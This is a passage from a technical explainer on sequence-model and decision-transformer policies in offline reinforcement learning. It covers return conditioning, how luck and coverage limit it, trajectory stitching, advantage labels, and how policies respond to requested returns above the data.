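# Sequence-model policies outside their training data: requested outcomes, accumulating errors and sampling temperature

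## Sequence models that choose actions

A sequence model takes the beginning of a sequence and gives a probability for each possible next item. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words) and the training data are text. Sequence models can also be trained on records of behaviour. Given a log of what a driver saw and did, moment by moment, a sequence model can predict the next turn of the wheel, and its predictions can then be used to steer a real car. A model used to choose actions in this way is a *sequence-model policy*. In reinforcement learning, the study of learning to act from rewards, a "policy" is any rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action.

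Driving is harder for a sequence model than predicting what a driver will do. All of its training inputs come from the log, but when the model drives, its inputs depend on its own earlier choices. An operator may also ask for a result that no driver in the log achieved.

### Prediction with the log loss, action in a loop

The full record of one run is a *trajectory*. In its simplest form it lists states (or observations) and actions in time order:

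s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T

T is the *horizon*, the number of steps in the run. At each step the model receives everything up to s_t and returns a probability for every available action. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the *log loss*, summed over all steps of all recorded runs:

loss = −Σ ln π(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t)

π is the model's probability for the action in the log. If the model gave that action 90%, the loss for the step is 0.105. If it gave 1%, the loss is 4.6, and if it gave zero, the loss is infinite. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose drivers at a junction went left 70% of the time and right 30%, and nothing in the record distinguishes the cases. The best predictor then outputs 70% and 30%. It also matches the frequency of bad habits, so if the drivers ran a red light once in a thousand chances, it gives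 that action 0.1%.

This is *behaviour cloning*. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as reducing imitation to ordinary supervised prediction. The literature usually calls the demonstrator an "expert", but the paper allows it to be any policy, good or bad. The neutral name for whatever people or programs produced the trajectories is the *behaviour policy*, β.

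To act, the program feeds the model the history so far, draws an action from the model's probabilities, executes it, and appends the action and the new observation to the history. It then repeats these steps. Nothing in the training objective includes this loop. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token training seems to leave out the feedback that arises when each output depends on earlier outputs of the same, possibly imperfect, model.

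Rohatgi and colleagues also define the link to language models exactly. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. Under this definition, next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. When a language model works as an agent, the environment also includes an outside world. Some of the model's tokens form a *tool call*, such as a command to edit a file or run a search. Software executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input.

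A step of such an agent can mean a token or a tool call. A single call may take dozens of tokens, so an error rate of 0.1% per token is far worse than 0.1% per call. Developers usually train these models further with reinforcement learning, which leaves the acting loop unchanged but means the models no longer simply reproduce the frequencies in the recorded data.

### Asking for a return

When the data include both good and poor runs, cloning imitates both. In 2019 two groups concurrently proposed fixing this by giving the model each recorded run's *return*, the sum of rewards over the run, as a measure of how well it turned out.

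*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) named the idea for its reversal of roles. Standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards, while the upside-down version takes a desired reward as an input and maps it to an action. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a working algorithm and illustrated it with a small environment. From state s₀, action a₁ gives a reward of 2 and leads to s₁, while action a₂ gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. From s₁, the only action, a₃, gives a reward of −1 and ends the run. The dataset contains every possible trajectory. In s₀, the correct action is a₁ for a return of 2 in one step and a₂ for a return of 1 in one step. For a return of 1 over two steps, it is a₁ again, since 2 − 1 = 1.

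In general the answer is a ratio of counts:

P(a | s, return, number of steps) = N_a / N

N counts the recorded stretches that start in s and have the requested length and total reward, and N_a counts how many of these began with action a. In any realistic environment most of these counts are zero, so a neural network has to learn an approximation that also covers cases between and beyond the recorded ones. Srivastava and colleagues wanted this generalization, and they give the example of an agent that has hit a ball a few times and should work out that a faster ball needs a harder hit.

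In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) made the most direct case for using bad data, arguing that a mediocre run correctly demonstrates how to get a mediocre return. They tried requesting either the total return or the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action turned out than the usual result from that state. Requesting the advantage worked better, but neither version matched the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

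The version that made the idea popular came two years later. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT models, and gave it a long stretch of history. Each time step contributes three tokens:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

R̂_t is the *return-to-go*, the sum of rewards from step t to the end. In training, the program computes it from the finished record. At run time the future is unknown, so an operator supplies the first number as a request. One step of a game, with a requested return of 90, goes like this:

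1. The input ends with the return-to-go, 90, and the current state.
2. The network gives a probability for each action, and the program picks one, say "fire".
3. The game pays a reward of 10 and moves to a new state.
4. The program subtracts: 90 − 10 = 80. It appends 80 and the new state to the input, and the next step begins.

The network takes only the last K steps as input, which make up 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for most of their Atari games and K = 50 for Pong. For continuous actions, such as the forces in a simulated leg, they replaced the log loss with squared error, and the network outputs a single action instead of a distribution to sample from.

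Most of those return tokens may be unnecessary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward already received, so only the latest one specifies the future return being requested. Their model omits the older ones, reducing the input from 3K tokens to 2K, and it outscored the original on standard simulated locomotion tasks.

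Without the return tokens, a decision transformer simply does behaviour cloning. Chen and colleagues built their cloning baseline for Atari this way, with the same network and settings. Their Key-to-Door experiment shows most clearly how much requesting a return can add. In this small grid world, the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty one, and reach a door in the third. It earns a reward only if it has the key. The training data were 10,000 runs of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. The clone succeeded in 1.6% of runs and the decision transformer in 94.6%. Cloning only the successful runs worked just as well, at 95.1%, so in this case the request had roughly the same effect as filtering the data.

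*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, applied a simplified form of the idea to robotics. It trained a robot model whose request is a short text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". A second network estimates from the camera images how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action is labelled positive if it leaves the robot further ahead than that estimate implied, by more than a threshold set for the task. Corrections by human operators are always labelled positive. The full method, called RECAP, more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso making and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. RECAP also included new practice runs and the human corrections, so the label accounts for only part of the improvement.

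The company's next model takes a more detailed request. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labelled each training episode with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time they always ask for quality 5 and no mistake. A version trained without these labels did worse on every task in the comparison.

Work on both lines continued through late 2026. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) applies RECAP to desktop manipulation, and *Decision Titan* (2026) gives the decision transformer a longer memory. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which uses RECAP as a baseline, uses filtering instead of conditioning. Its fleet of 96 robots imitates only its successful runs and uses the failures to decide which parts of those runs to practise most.

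### From scores to a drawn action

Where the options form a list, as with tokens or game buttons, the network first produces a score z for each one. The *softmax* formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a *temperature* controls how sharply it separates them. Most authors write the temperature as T. Since T already stands for the horizon, τ is the temperature below:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

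At temperature 1, the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a perfect predictor takes each action as often as the demonstrators did, including at red lights.

A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero. Software therefore treats it as a special case and picks the option with the highest score, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. At the 70/30 junction, the model then turns left every time.

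Sampling at temperature 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three options at 90%, 9% and 1% become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the least likely option gains the most in proportion. This temperature is unusually high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0 as the usual choice for code and mathematics, 0.7 for factual tasks and 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing. Practitioners also tend to combine temperature with a *truncation sampler*, a rule that removes unlikely options before the draw, because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, high temperatures increase the total probability of unlikely options.

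### Two ways to leave the training data

An input is *out-of-distribution* when it is rare or absent in the training data. A sequence-model policy can receive such an input in two ways, which need different remedies.

The first way a policy can end up outside its training data is through the request itself. If an operator asks for a return of 5 in the toy environment of Srivastava and colleagues, there is no recorded example of that outcome. The ratio of counts is zero over zero, but a neural network will still output an action. This can happen at the first step, before the policy has made any mistake. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of decision transformers generally make such requests, setting the first return-to-go above the maximum theoretical return to push the model towards better runs.

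Other methods request outcomes closer to those in the training data. Srivastava and colleagues tested their agents by requesting the average return of the best episodes so far. Ai and colleagues request a speed that 15% of the recorded episodes for the task matched or beat. A label such as "Advantage: positive" is safer still because it occurs throughout the training data, but the policy can still receive it in an unfamiliar state.

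A policy can also leave its training data by reaching unfamiliar states. For example, a driving policy trained by behaviour cloning may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The demonstrators hardly ever drifted, so the log contains few examples of how to steer back, and the policy's next prediction is less reliable than its last. Foster and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which small early deviations carry a policy into regions where it imitates less accurately. This can happen without a requested outcome, so behaviour cloning and language-model agents are as exposed to it as decision transformers are.

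The routes can also combine partway through a run. Subtracting a negative reward raises the return-to-go, so a penalty of 10 turns a request for 90 into a request for 100, with fewer steps left to collect it. Srivastava and colleagues encountered this problem in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and capped the request at an estimate of the highest achievable return.

A policy can also cause trouble without taking either route. For example, a coding agent sampled at temperature 1 might make T = 1,000 tool calls in a run. At each call, it has a probability ε = 0.001 (0.1%) of taking an *unwanted action*, one that its designers do not want whether or not it lowers the score on the task. In this case, the unwanted action is deleting a file that nobody asked it to touch. The agent makes an average of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 such deletion per run, although some runs will contain none and others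 several.

The 0.1% may arise because the model misjudged the situation, or because it faithfully copied demonstrators who also deleted a stray file once in a thousand steps. In the second case, a better predictor would not help, and asking for a high return would help only if the deletions lowered the recorded score.

The example also assumes that the rate stays at 0.1% for the whole run. The rate may not stay there after the first deletion, because the agent is then working in a damaged project and its input includes a record that it deleted a file.

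## What conditioning on a high return computes

In the toy environment of Srivastava and colleagues, the right answer to a request was a ratio of counts: the share of matching recorded stretches that began with each action. A return-conditioned policy trained with the log loss on unlimited data learns this same share. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, used Bayes' rule to split it into parts that are easier to interpret:

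π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

A policy conditioned on a requested return g copies the recorded behaviour after reweighting each action by how often g followed it. It starts from β(a | s), how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s. It then multiplies this by P(g | s, a), how often g followed when that action was taken in that state, and divides by P(g | s), how often g followed from that state overall.

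Suppose demonstrators in some state chose action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time. A return of 10 followed A in 5% of cases and B in 40%, and all other runs returned 0. A return of 10 therefore occurred in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 12% of cases. A policy conditioned on a return of 10 picks A with probability 0.04 / 0.12, or one third, and B with probability two thirds. Always choosing B would be best, since B is eight times as likely to return 10. The policy still chooses A a third of the time because the demonstrators chose it so often.

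The formula uses only the chance of getting exactly g and ignores how good or bad an action's other outcomes are, so it does not maximise expected return. P(g | s, a) also depends on what the demonstrators did afterwards, so a good first move gets little credit if they usually followed it with bad ones. An action they never took keeps a probability of zero.

### A cautious improvement

When the request is "succeed", and success is also what the operator cares about, the reweighting is safe. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. It also shows that, for a one-step task, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success probability across the recorded actions, divided by the square of its mean. In the example above, the success rate rises by 136%, from 12% to about 28%, whereas always choosing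 B would give 40%.

The gain is very small when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy picks them equally often. Conditioning on success gives a policy that picks the worse option 49.5% of the time and the better one 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement, since the best policy succeeds 50.5% of the time. More data would not help, because the result is the same even with unlimited data.

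The same mathematics applies to a common way of training language models, in which developers sample many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Small gains can add up if the procedure is repeated with fresh samples, although Russo notes that progress could stall because nothing forces the policy to explore.

### When the policy delivers what the operator asked for

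For numerical returns, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound on how far the result can fall short of the request. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy has a probability of at least α of collecting exactly the requested return.
- **A nearly deterministic environment.** For every state and action there is one normal reward and one normal next state, and the chance of anything else is at most ε.
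- **Consistent conditioning.** After each step, the request falls by the reward just received, as in a decision transformer.

With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the theorem then gives:

average requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε (1/α + 2) T²

The paper writes the horizon as H. In this formula, ε measures randomness in the environment, not the policy's per-step error rate. The theorem assumes the policy is a perfect predictor with unlimited data.

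If ε is zero and α is above zero, the right-hand side is zero and the policy achieves exactly the return the operator requested. Requesting the best achievable return then produces an optimal policy. When coverage is low, even a little randomness greatly weakens the guarantee. Over 10 steps with a maximum return of 10, an ε of 0.001 and a coverage of 10% limit the shortfall to 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2. At 0.1% coverage, the limit is about 100, which guarantees nothing because it is far above the maximum return.

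A second bound covers the prediction errors of a model trained on limited data. These errors reduce the return by at most a further (C/α) T² √(2L), where L measures how far the model's predictions are from the true frequencies, C measures how much more often the ideal policy visits any state than the demonstrators did, and α is the lowest coverage at any state. Because coverage is also in the denominator here, requesting a rarely achieved return makes the policy more sensitive both to chance events and to its own prediction errors.

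### Luck mistaken for skill

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the dependence on randomness with a one-step example. One action always gives a return of 1 − ε, while the other gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The demonstrators chose each action half the time. With ε = 0.01, the first action gives 0.99 and the second averages 0.01.

When an operator asks for a return of 1, the policy always chooses the gamble. The safe action never returns exactly 1, so its weight in the formula is 0.5 × 0 / 0.005 = 0. The policy therefore gets an average return of 0.01, when the safe action would have guaranteed 0.99.

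Asking for 0.99 would fix this case, but changing the request doesn't always help. In another example, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.01; otherwise, both return 0. The demonstrators chose the bad action 99% of the time. Among the runs that returned 1, half used each action, so a policy asked for 1 picks between them evenly and averages 0.5. The only other return in the data is 0, so there is no better request. The policy's average is far above the demonstrators' average of about 0.02, but also far below the optimum of 0.99.

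Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a similar trap and trained a decision transformer on it. Their gambling environment offers three actions, which the behaviour policy picks equally often. One always pays 1. One of the other two is a gamble that loses 2.5 on average but sometimes also pays 1. Of the recorded runs that collected 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble. A policy asked for 1 therefore averages

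2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data would only make the model's estimates of these proportions more precise. Even with the best requested return, the trained decision transformer averaged −0.02. Paster and colleagues also ran tests on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

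The gambler's winning runs are bad examples because they leave out the times the same bets lost. Paster and colleagues give an exact condition for avoiding this problem. If the data contain an outcome, a policy conditioned on it achieves it reliably if and only if knowing that a run ended that way gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions taken. Returns in a game of chance don't meet this condition, because knowing that the gambler won gives information about how the bets turned out.

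Conditioning on a minimum return instead of an exact one stops helping when the minimum is set too high. Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably returns close to 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with results mostly near 0 or 1. The steady option exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, against roughly 30% for a typical volatile one, so conditioning on returns above 0.8 favours the steady option. But it exceeds 0.99 only about 1.5% of the time, against about 6% for a typical volatile one. A high enough threshold therefore selects for volatility and makes the policy worse than the recorded behaviour.

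The problem rarely showed up in early benchmarks, because Atari games and simulated locomotion are close to deterministic. Writing text is too, because the environment only appends the chosen token. But when an agent calls tools, the results can depend on chance. If a software test sometimes passes by chance, for example, some runs recorded as successes will contain bad code.

### Good returns can be exponentially rare

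Without any randomness in the environment, the theorem still requires coverage, and coverage can shrink exponentially with the horizon. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task to show this. The first action chooses between two branches:

- On the good branch, the right action pays 1 per step, but the demonstrators take it only 10% of the time.
- On the poor branch, the right action pays 0.5 per step, and they take it 50% of the time.

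A wrong action on either branch ends the rewards. A return of 3 takes three right actions in a row on the good branch, which has a chance of 0.1³ = 0.1%, and six on the poor branch, which has a chance of 0.5⁶ = 1.6%. A policy conditioned on a return of 3 therefore favors the poor branch, as it does for every whole-number return from 1 up to half the horizon.

Only a requested return above T/2 rules out the poor branch, where the return cannot exceed T/2. Such a return requires more than T/2 correct actions in a row on the good branch, which happens with probability below 10^(−T/2). For a 20-step task, the training data would need on the order of 10 billion runs to contain one example.

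*Dynamic programming*, the approach behind standard methods such as Q-learning, avoids this problem by working with single steps. It estimates an action's value from the reward it brings and the value of the state it leads to. Ordinary data contain plenty of examples of each step in this task, so dynamic programming can identify the good branch as better even if the data include no complete good run.

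Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same problem when they trained neural networks. In their simulation, a point moves around a plane with a goal in the centre, and the training data come from a random walk that drifts towards one corner. When a ring of negative rewards surrounded the goal, almost no run in the data had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, they performed well, although a dynamic-programming method did better.

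### Why these policies rarely join trajectories

Suppose some recorded runs start at the bottom of a maze, pass through a junction and reach a dead end. Others start on the left, pass through the same junction and reach the goal. No single run goes from the bottom to the goal, but together they show how to get there. Combining them is called *trajectory stitching*.

The reweighting formula does not do this because it scores an action by what the demonstrators did next. No run from the bottom reached the goal, so the recorded chance of the goal's reward is zero for every action available there. A decision transformer has a further problem because its input includes the history. When it reaches the junction from the bottom, every record with a matching history continues to the dead end.

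Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a maze much like this one. A decision transformer failed completely, but RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network that receives only the current state, did nearly as well as the dynamic-programming methods. RvS succeeded mostly by imitation, because the usual behaviour at the start happened to lead to the junction. When they added runs that headed right from the same start, RvS failed too.

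Better coverage of individual actions does not solve the problem. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves this for policies that receive only the current state and the return-to-go. Every algorithm that trains such policies falls short by at least half a point of reward on at least one deterministic task, even when the data include every action in every state. The proof uses two tasks with different rewards that produce identical training data once the rewards are summed into returns-to-go, so no algorithm can distinguish the tasks from those data.

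One remedy is to generate the missing runs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues train one model to predict how the environment responds and another to imitate the demonstrators. They let the two models interact to produce artificial runs, some of which join pieces of different recorded runs, and train a return-conditioned policy on the artificial runs. The method outperformed earlier ones on several simulated robotics problems. Rare combinations become easier to collect this way, but they are still just as rare, so the method would need to generate billions of runs in the two-branch task above.

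Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, change the request instead. At every step, they ask for the best return-to-go recorded from the current state, rather than subtracting rewards from an initial figure. At the bottom of the maze this return is zero, so the policy copies the usual route up. At the junction the best recorded return comes from the runs that reached the goal, so they request that return.

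In practice, a second network estimates this figure as a high quantile of the recorded returns, and the right quantile depends on the data's coverage. In a maze where 10% of the runs reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed. Across nine standard locomotion datasets, RvS scored a total of 602 with the estimated requests, up from 524 with the best of three fixed requests. A decision transformer improved less, from 673 to 688, while a method that also used dynamic programming scored 808. On medium-sized mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, RvS scored below 1 out of 100 with or without the estimated requests.

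Asking for the highest recorded return also raises the problem of luck again. In the example with the safe return of 0.99, the highest recorded return is the 1 from the gamble. Asking for a somewhat lower quantile of the recorded returns would avoid the gamble, but could also miss a good route that the demonstrators rarely took.

### Removing luck from the request

Paster and colleagues proposed conditioning on the part of the outcome that the agent controls. Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

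1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards it when the cluster label helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the label helps to predict how the environment will respond.
2. The method calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions as before, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling environment, a cluster can hold all the runs that took the same action. Winning and losing gambles then both get the label −2.5, and only the safe action gets the label 1. ESPER scored a perfect 1.0 there. In 2048 it won 81% of games, against 57% for the decision transformer and 70% for CQL, a dynamic-programming method. However, ESPER needs to learn a reasonable model of the environment, and its results vary with the clustering.

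When two very different behaviours have the same average return, a policy asked for that average will still mix them, as Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Dichotomy of Control*. The paper replaces the return with a learned code that describes how the run will go. Training prevents the code from containing any information about upcoming rewards or states beyond what the history and the current action already reveal. At run time, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

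In one example, one action has a 1% chance of leading to a return of 100, and the other always returns 10. A raw return of 100 reveals that the 1% event occurred. The learned code can reveal only which action the agent took, so the program compares the actions' average returns, 1 and 10, and picks the second action.

### Advantage labels

The robot models π*0.6 and π0.7 were part of a broader shift from raw returns to other labels of quality. An advantage label compares estimated average returns instead of using the outcome of a single run, which removes much of the luck. It can also help with stitching if the estimates come from dynamic programming, because a good first move then gets credit for what the agent could do next.

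A numerical advantage request has the same flaw as a numerical return request, as Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, explain. The policy matches the number instead of trying to exceed it. If three equally common actions have advantages of −1, 0 and 1, a request for 0 selects the middle action and avoids the best one. They aim for a different reweighting:

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / b)

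A is the advantage, and a smaller b means a stronger preference for high values. With b = 1, the three actions get probabilities of about 9%, 24% and 67%.

Zhou and Levine also found that the request has little effect on the actions of networks trained in the ordinary way. On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the robot's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the network generates them. Performance was the same whichever value they requested, and switching to a transformer did not help. The data usually contain only one action for each state, so the network can learn little about how better and worse actions in the same state differ.

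Their remedy is to sample extra actions from a cloned policy, estimate the advantage of each, and also train on those. A separate network learns only how the requested advantage should change the cloned behaviour. To choose an action, the program compares the network's output for a high advantage with its output for a low one and shifts the action in the direction of the difference. On 26 tasks, the method outperformed the earlier ones they tested. The comparison step mattered mainly on the six tasks with near-expert demonstrations. On the other 20, requesting a high advantage without the comparison worked about as well once the network had learned to respond to the request.

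A yes-or-no label is a simpler way to avoid the matching problem, because every action above the threshold gets the same label. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, labels an action positive if its advantage is above the 70th percentile. Training therefore treats an excellent action the same as one just above the threshold. Zhou and Levine say this loss of detail is why an earlier guidance method based on positive-advantage actions usually did worse than theirs.

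Advantage labels also sacrifice some of the simplicity that made return conditioning attractive. Zhou and Levine calculate theirs with IQL, a dynamic-programming method, and leave the handling of noisy estimates to future work. Return conditioning can still outperform dynamic programming when data are scarce. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had only 25 human demonstrations for a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, and the decision transformer beat both dynamic-programming methods they tried. Dynamic programming performed as well as the decision transformer when 5,000 expert trajectories were available.

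## Asking for a return higher than any in the training data

When no recorded run achieved the requested return, neither the reweighting formula nor the training loss specifies which actions the model should take. The loss sums the model's errors over the states and returns in the data, so a return that never occurs there contributes nothing to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a request far above the recorded returns as a request for extrapolation, which the training objective does not constrain.

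Suppose the recorded runs of a walking robot have returns from 0 to 50, and every run with return g used a motor power of g/100. Three networks could fit these data perfectly:

- One outputs g/100 for every g, so a request for 80 produces a power of 0.8.
- Another outputs g/100 up to a request of 50, then stays at 0.5.
- A third outputs g/100 up to 50, then drops towards zero.

All three networks have the same training loss. The design of the network, the spread of the data and the details of training determine which one the operator gets. Even the first network may not achieve a return of 80, because the robot might fall over at a power of 0.8.

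Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe three possible outcomes. A policy can *extrapolate*, achieving the requested return even though no recorded run did. It can *level off* near the best recorded return, or it can *collapse*, doing much worse than if asked for a lower return. They consider extrapolation hard and perhaps impossible with poor data, so they aim for policies that level off.

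### A plain network collapses and a transformer levels off

Nguyen and colleagues compared two return-conditioned policies on walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. They used three standard datasets:

- *Medium-expert* combines a million steps from an expert policy with a million from a policy about a third as good.
- *Medium* contains a million steps from the weaker policy only.
- *Medium-replay* contains the practice runs from training a policy up to that weaker level, and most have low returns.

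The first was RvS, a plain network that took the requested return as an average reward per remaining step. The second was a decision transformer with a history of 20 steps.

On the two better datasets, both policies handled requests for returns above those recorded. On medium-replay, the return RvS achieved dropped quickly once the requested return passed a certain point, while the decision transformer's levelled off. The transformer receives returns and states as separate tokens, and its *attention* layers, which set how much each token draws on the others, can give the return tokens little weight. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this mechanism, which RvS lacks, protected the transformer from a similar drop.

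A test of this used DT-Concat, a decision transformer that joins the return and the state into a single token at each step, so the network cannot ignore the return without also ignoring the state. The return it achieved closely followed the return requested, but fell quickly once the request went outside the range of the data. The original transformer's results had therefore levelled off instead of falling because it received the return as a separate token, which it could ignore.

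A policy can respond steadily to high requested returns and still perform poorly. When asked for the expert's return, a decision transformer trained on the medium-replay data for hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 56 on a scale where 100 is expert level. RvS scored 88 with the same data.

The highest recorded return is also only a rough guide to which requests the training data cover. *Waypoint Transformer* (2023) examined the medium-expert data for walker2d, in which returns cluster around scores of 80 and 110. RvS and the paper's own method both had trouble reaching requested scores between 70 and 100, and RvS also failed between 30 and 60. The reasons are unclear, but a request can evidently fail even when the data contain both higher and lower returns.

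### The cost of ignoring the request

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined the attention weights of a decision transformer trained on medium-replay data for a simulated four-legged robot. In the first attention layer, the token used to choose the action attended mostly to state tokens and very little to return tokens. The weights must sum to 1, so attention to states leaves less for the requested return.

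If a policy delivers exactly the requested return, the return-to-go ends at zero. In this experiment it ended far below zero for every request, so the robot collected much more reward than the operator had asked for. Someone who only wants the highest score may not mind, but a game developer who wants an opponent for beginners needs the policy to play badly on request.

Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so that its predictions had to depend on the returns. They added an attention step in which states and actions attend only to return tokens, and a separate operation that scales and shifts each state and action by amounts computed from the return at the same timestep. These changes reduced the average gap between requested and obtained returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games, compared with the decision transformer.

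Restoring control could also bring back the danger seen with DT-Concat. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured how closely six methods followed requests across a wide range of returns. Averaged over nine datasets, the typical error was 21.4 points for the decision transformer and 18.6 for Tanaka and colleagues' version. But on the medium-replay data for halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, Tanaka and colleagues' version had an error of 50 points, against 31 for the decision transformer. Requests for returns above those in the data may have caused this, but the published averages do not separate them from other requests.

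Studies disagree about how much decision transformers respond to the return requested. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and obtained returns matched almost perfectly on halfcheetah, but Yang and Zhang later found almost no response on the same robot. The studies might disagree partly because they requested different ranges of returns.

### Training the network to level off

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first, *trajectory weighting*, makes high-return runs more common in training. It sorts the runs into 20 groups by return and samples each group in proportion to

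f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r_best − r_group) / κ)

Here f is the group's share of the runs, r_group is its average return and r_best is the highest return in the data. κ is the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile, so a group whose average return is at the 90th percentile gets an exponential factor of 1/e, or about 0.37. The first factor prevents a few exceptional runs from dominating. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.5 for a group containing 1% of the runs and 0.95 for one containing 20%.

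Weighting improved the response to high requests, but RvS still collapsed beyond the best recorded return. The second part, *conservative regularisation*, adds the missing term to the training loss. For runs above the 95th percentile, it raises the recorded return by a random amount, enough to reach or exceed the highest return in the data. If the best recorded return is 100, for example, a run that returned 96 might be labelled 130, but the network must still predict the run's original actions. It therefore learns to respond to requests above the best recorded return by copying the best runs.

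Restricting this to the best runs matters. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the top half of the runs, or to all of them, results on the walker2d medium-replay data were poor because the network learned to take mediocre actions when asked for high returns.

The table gives scores when the policies were asked for the expert's return. Nguyen and colleagues used both parts of the remedy for RvS, but the decision transformer's performance already levelled off without conservative regularisation.

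| Dataset | RvS | RvS with remedy | Decision transformer | Decision transformer with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The average gains were 18% for RvS and 8% for the decision transformer. More than 60% of the RvS gain came from the two halfcheetah datasets in the table, where the original network had failed badly. The dynamic-programming method CQL still had a higher average, at 80.6.

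A simpler fix is to *clip* the request, replacing anything above the highest recorded return with that return. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best request for plain RvS was the highest recorded return on two of the walker2d datasets, but 80% of that return on the medium dataset. Finding the best request requires running the policy, which may be expensive or dangerous. Clipping also rules out extrapolation, whereas conservative regularisation only discourages it.

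### Checking the request against estimated values

More recent methods use the estimated value of each action to make the policy respond consistently to the requested return. Yang and Zhang raise or lower the request during training and add a penalty to the loss if the estimated value of the chosen action moves in the opposite direction. Their method's average error was 9.0 points, compared with 21.4 for the decision transformer.

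Earlier methods used value estimates only to push policies towards high returns. Two of these methods, QT and QCS, scored well in Yang and Zhang's comparison but had average errors of 34 and 33 points. Their policies tended towards high returns whatever return was requested.

Yang and Zhang also prove that, if the data cover every action, their policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. Its behavior therefore levels off at very high requests, where it may do better than any complete recorded run. How well it does depends on the value estimates, and the method needs extra preparation to make them reliable when rewards are rare.

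Another approach checks the value at run time. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a system in which a transformer proposes actions for several requests close to the operator's. A *verifier* estimates the value of each action, and the program picks the action whose estimated value is closest to the original request. If the candidates have estimated values of 40, 55 and 70, the program picks the action valued at 55 for a request of 60 and the one valued at 70 for a request of 200.

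Pei and colleagues prove a simple bound for a single decision:

gap between request and true value ≤ gap for the best candidate + 2 × largest verifier error

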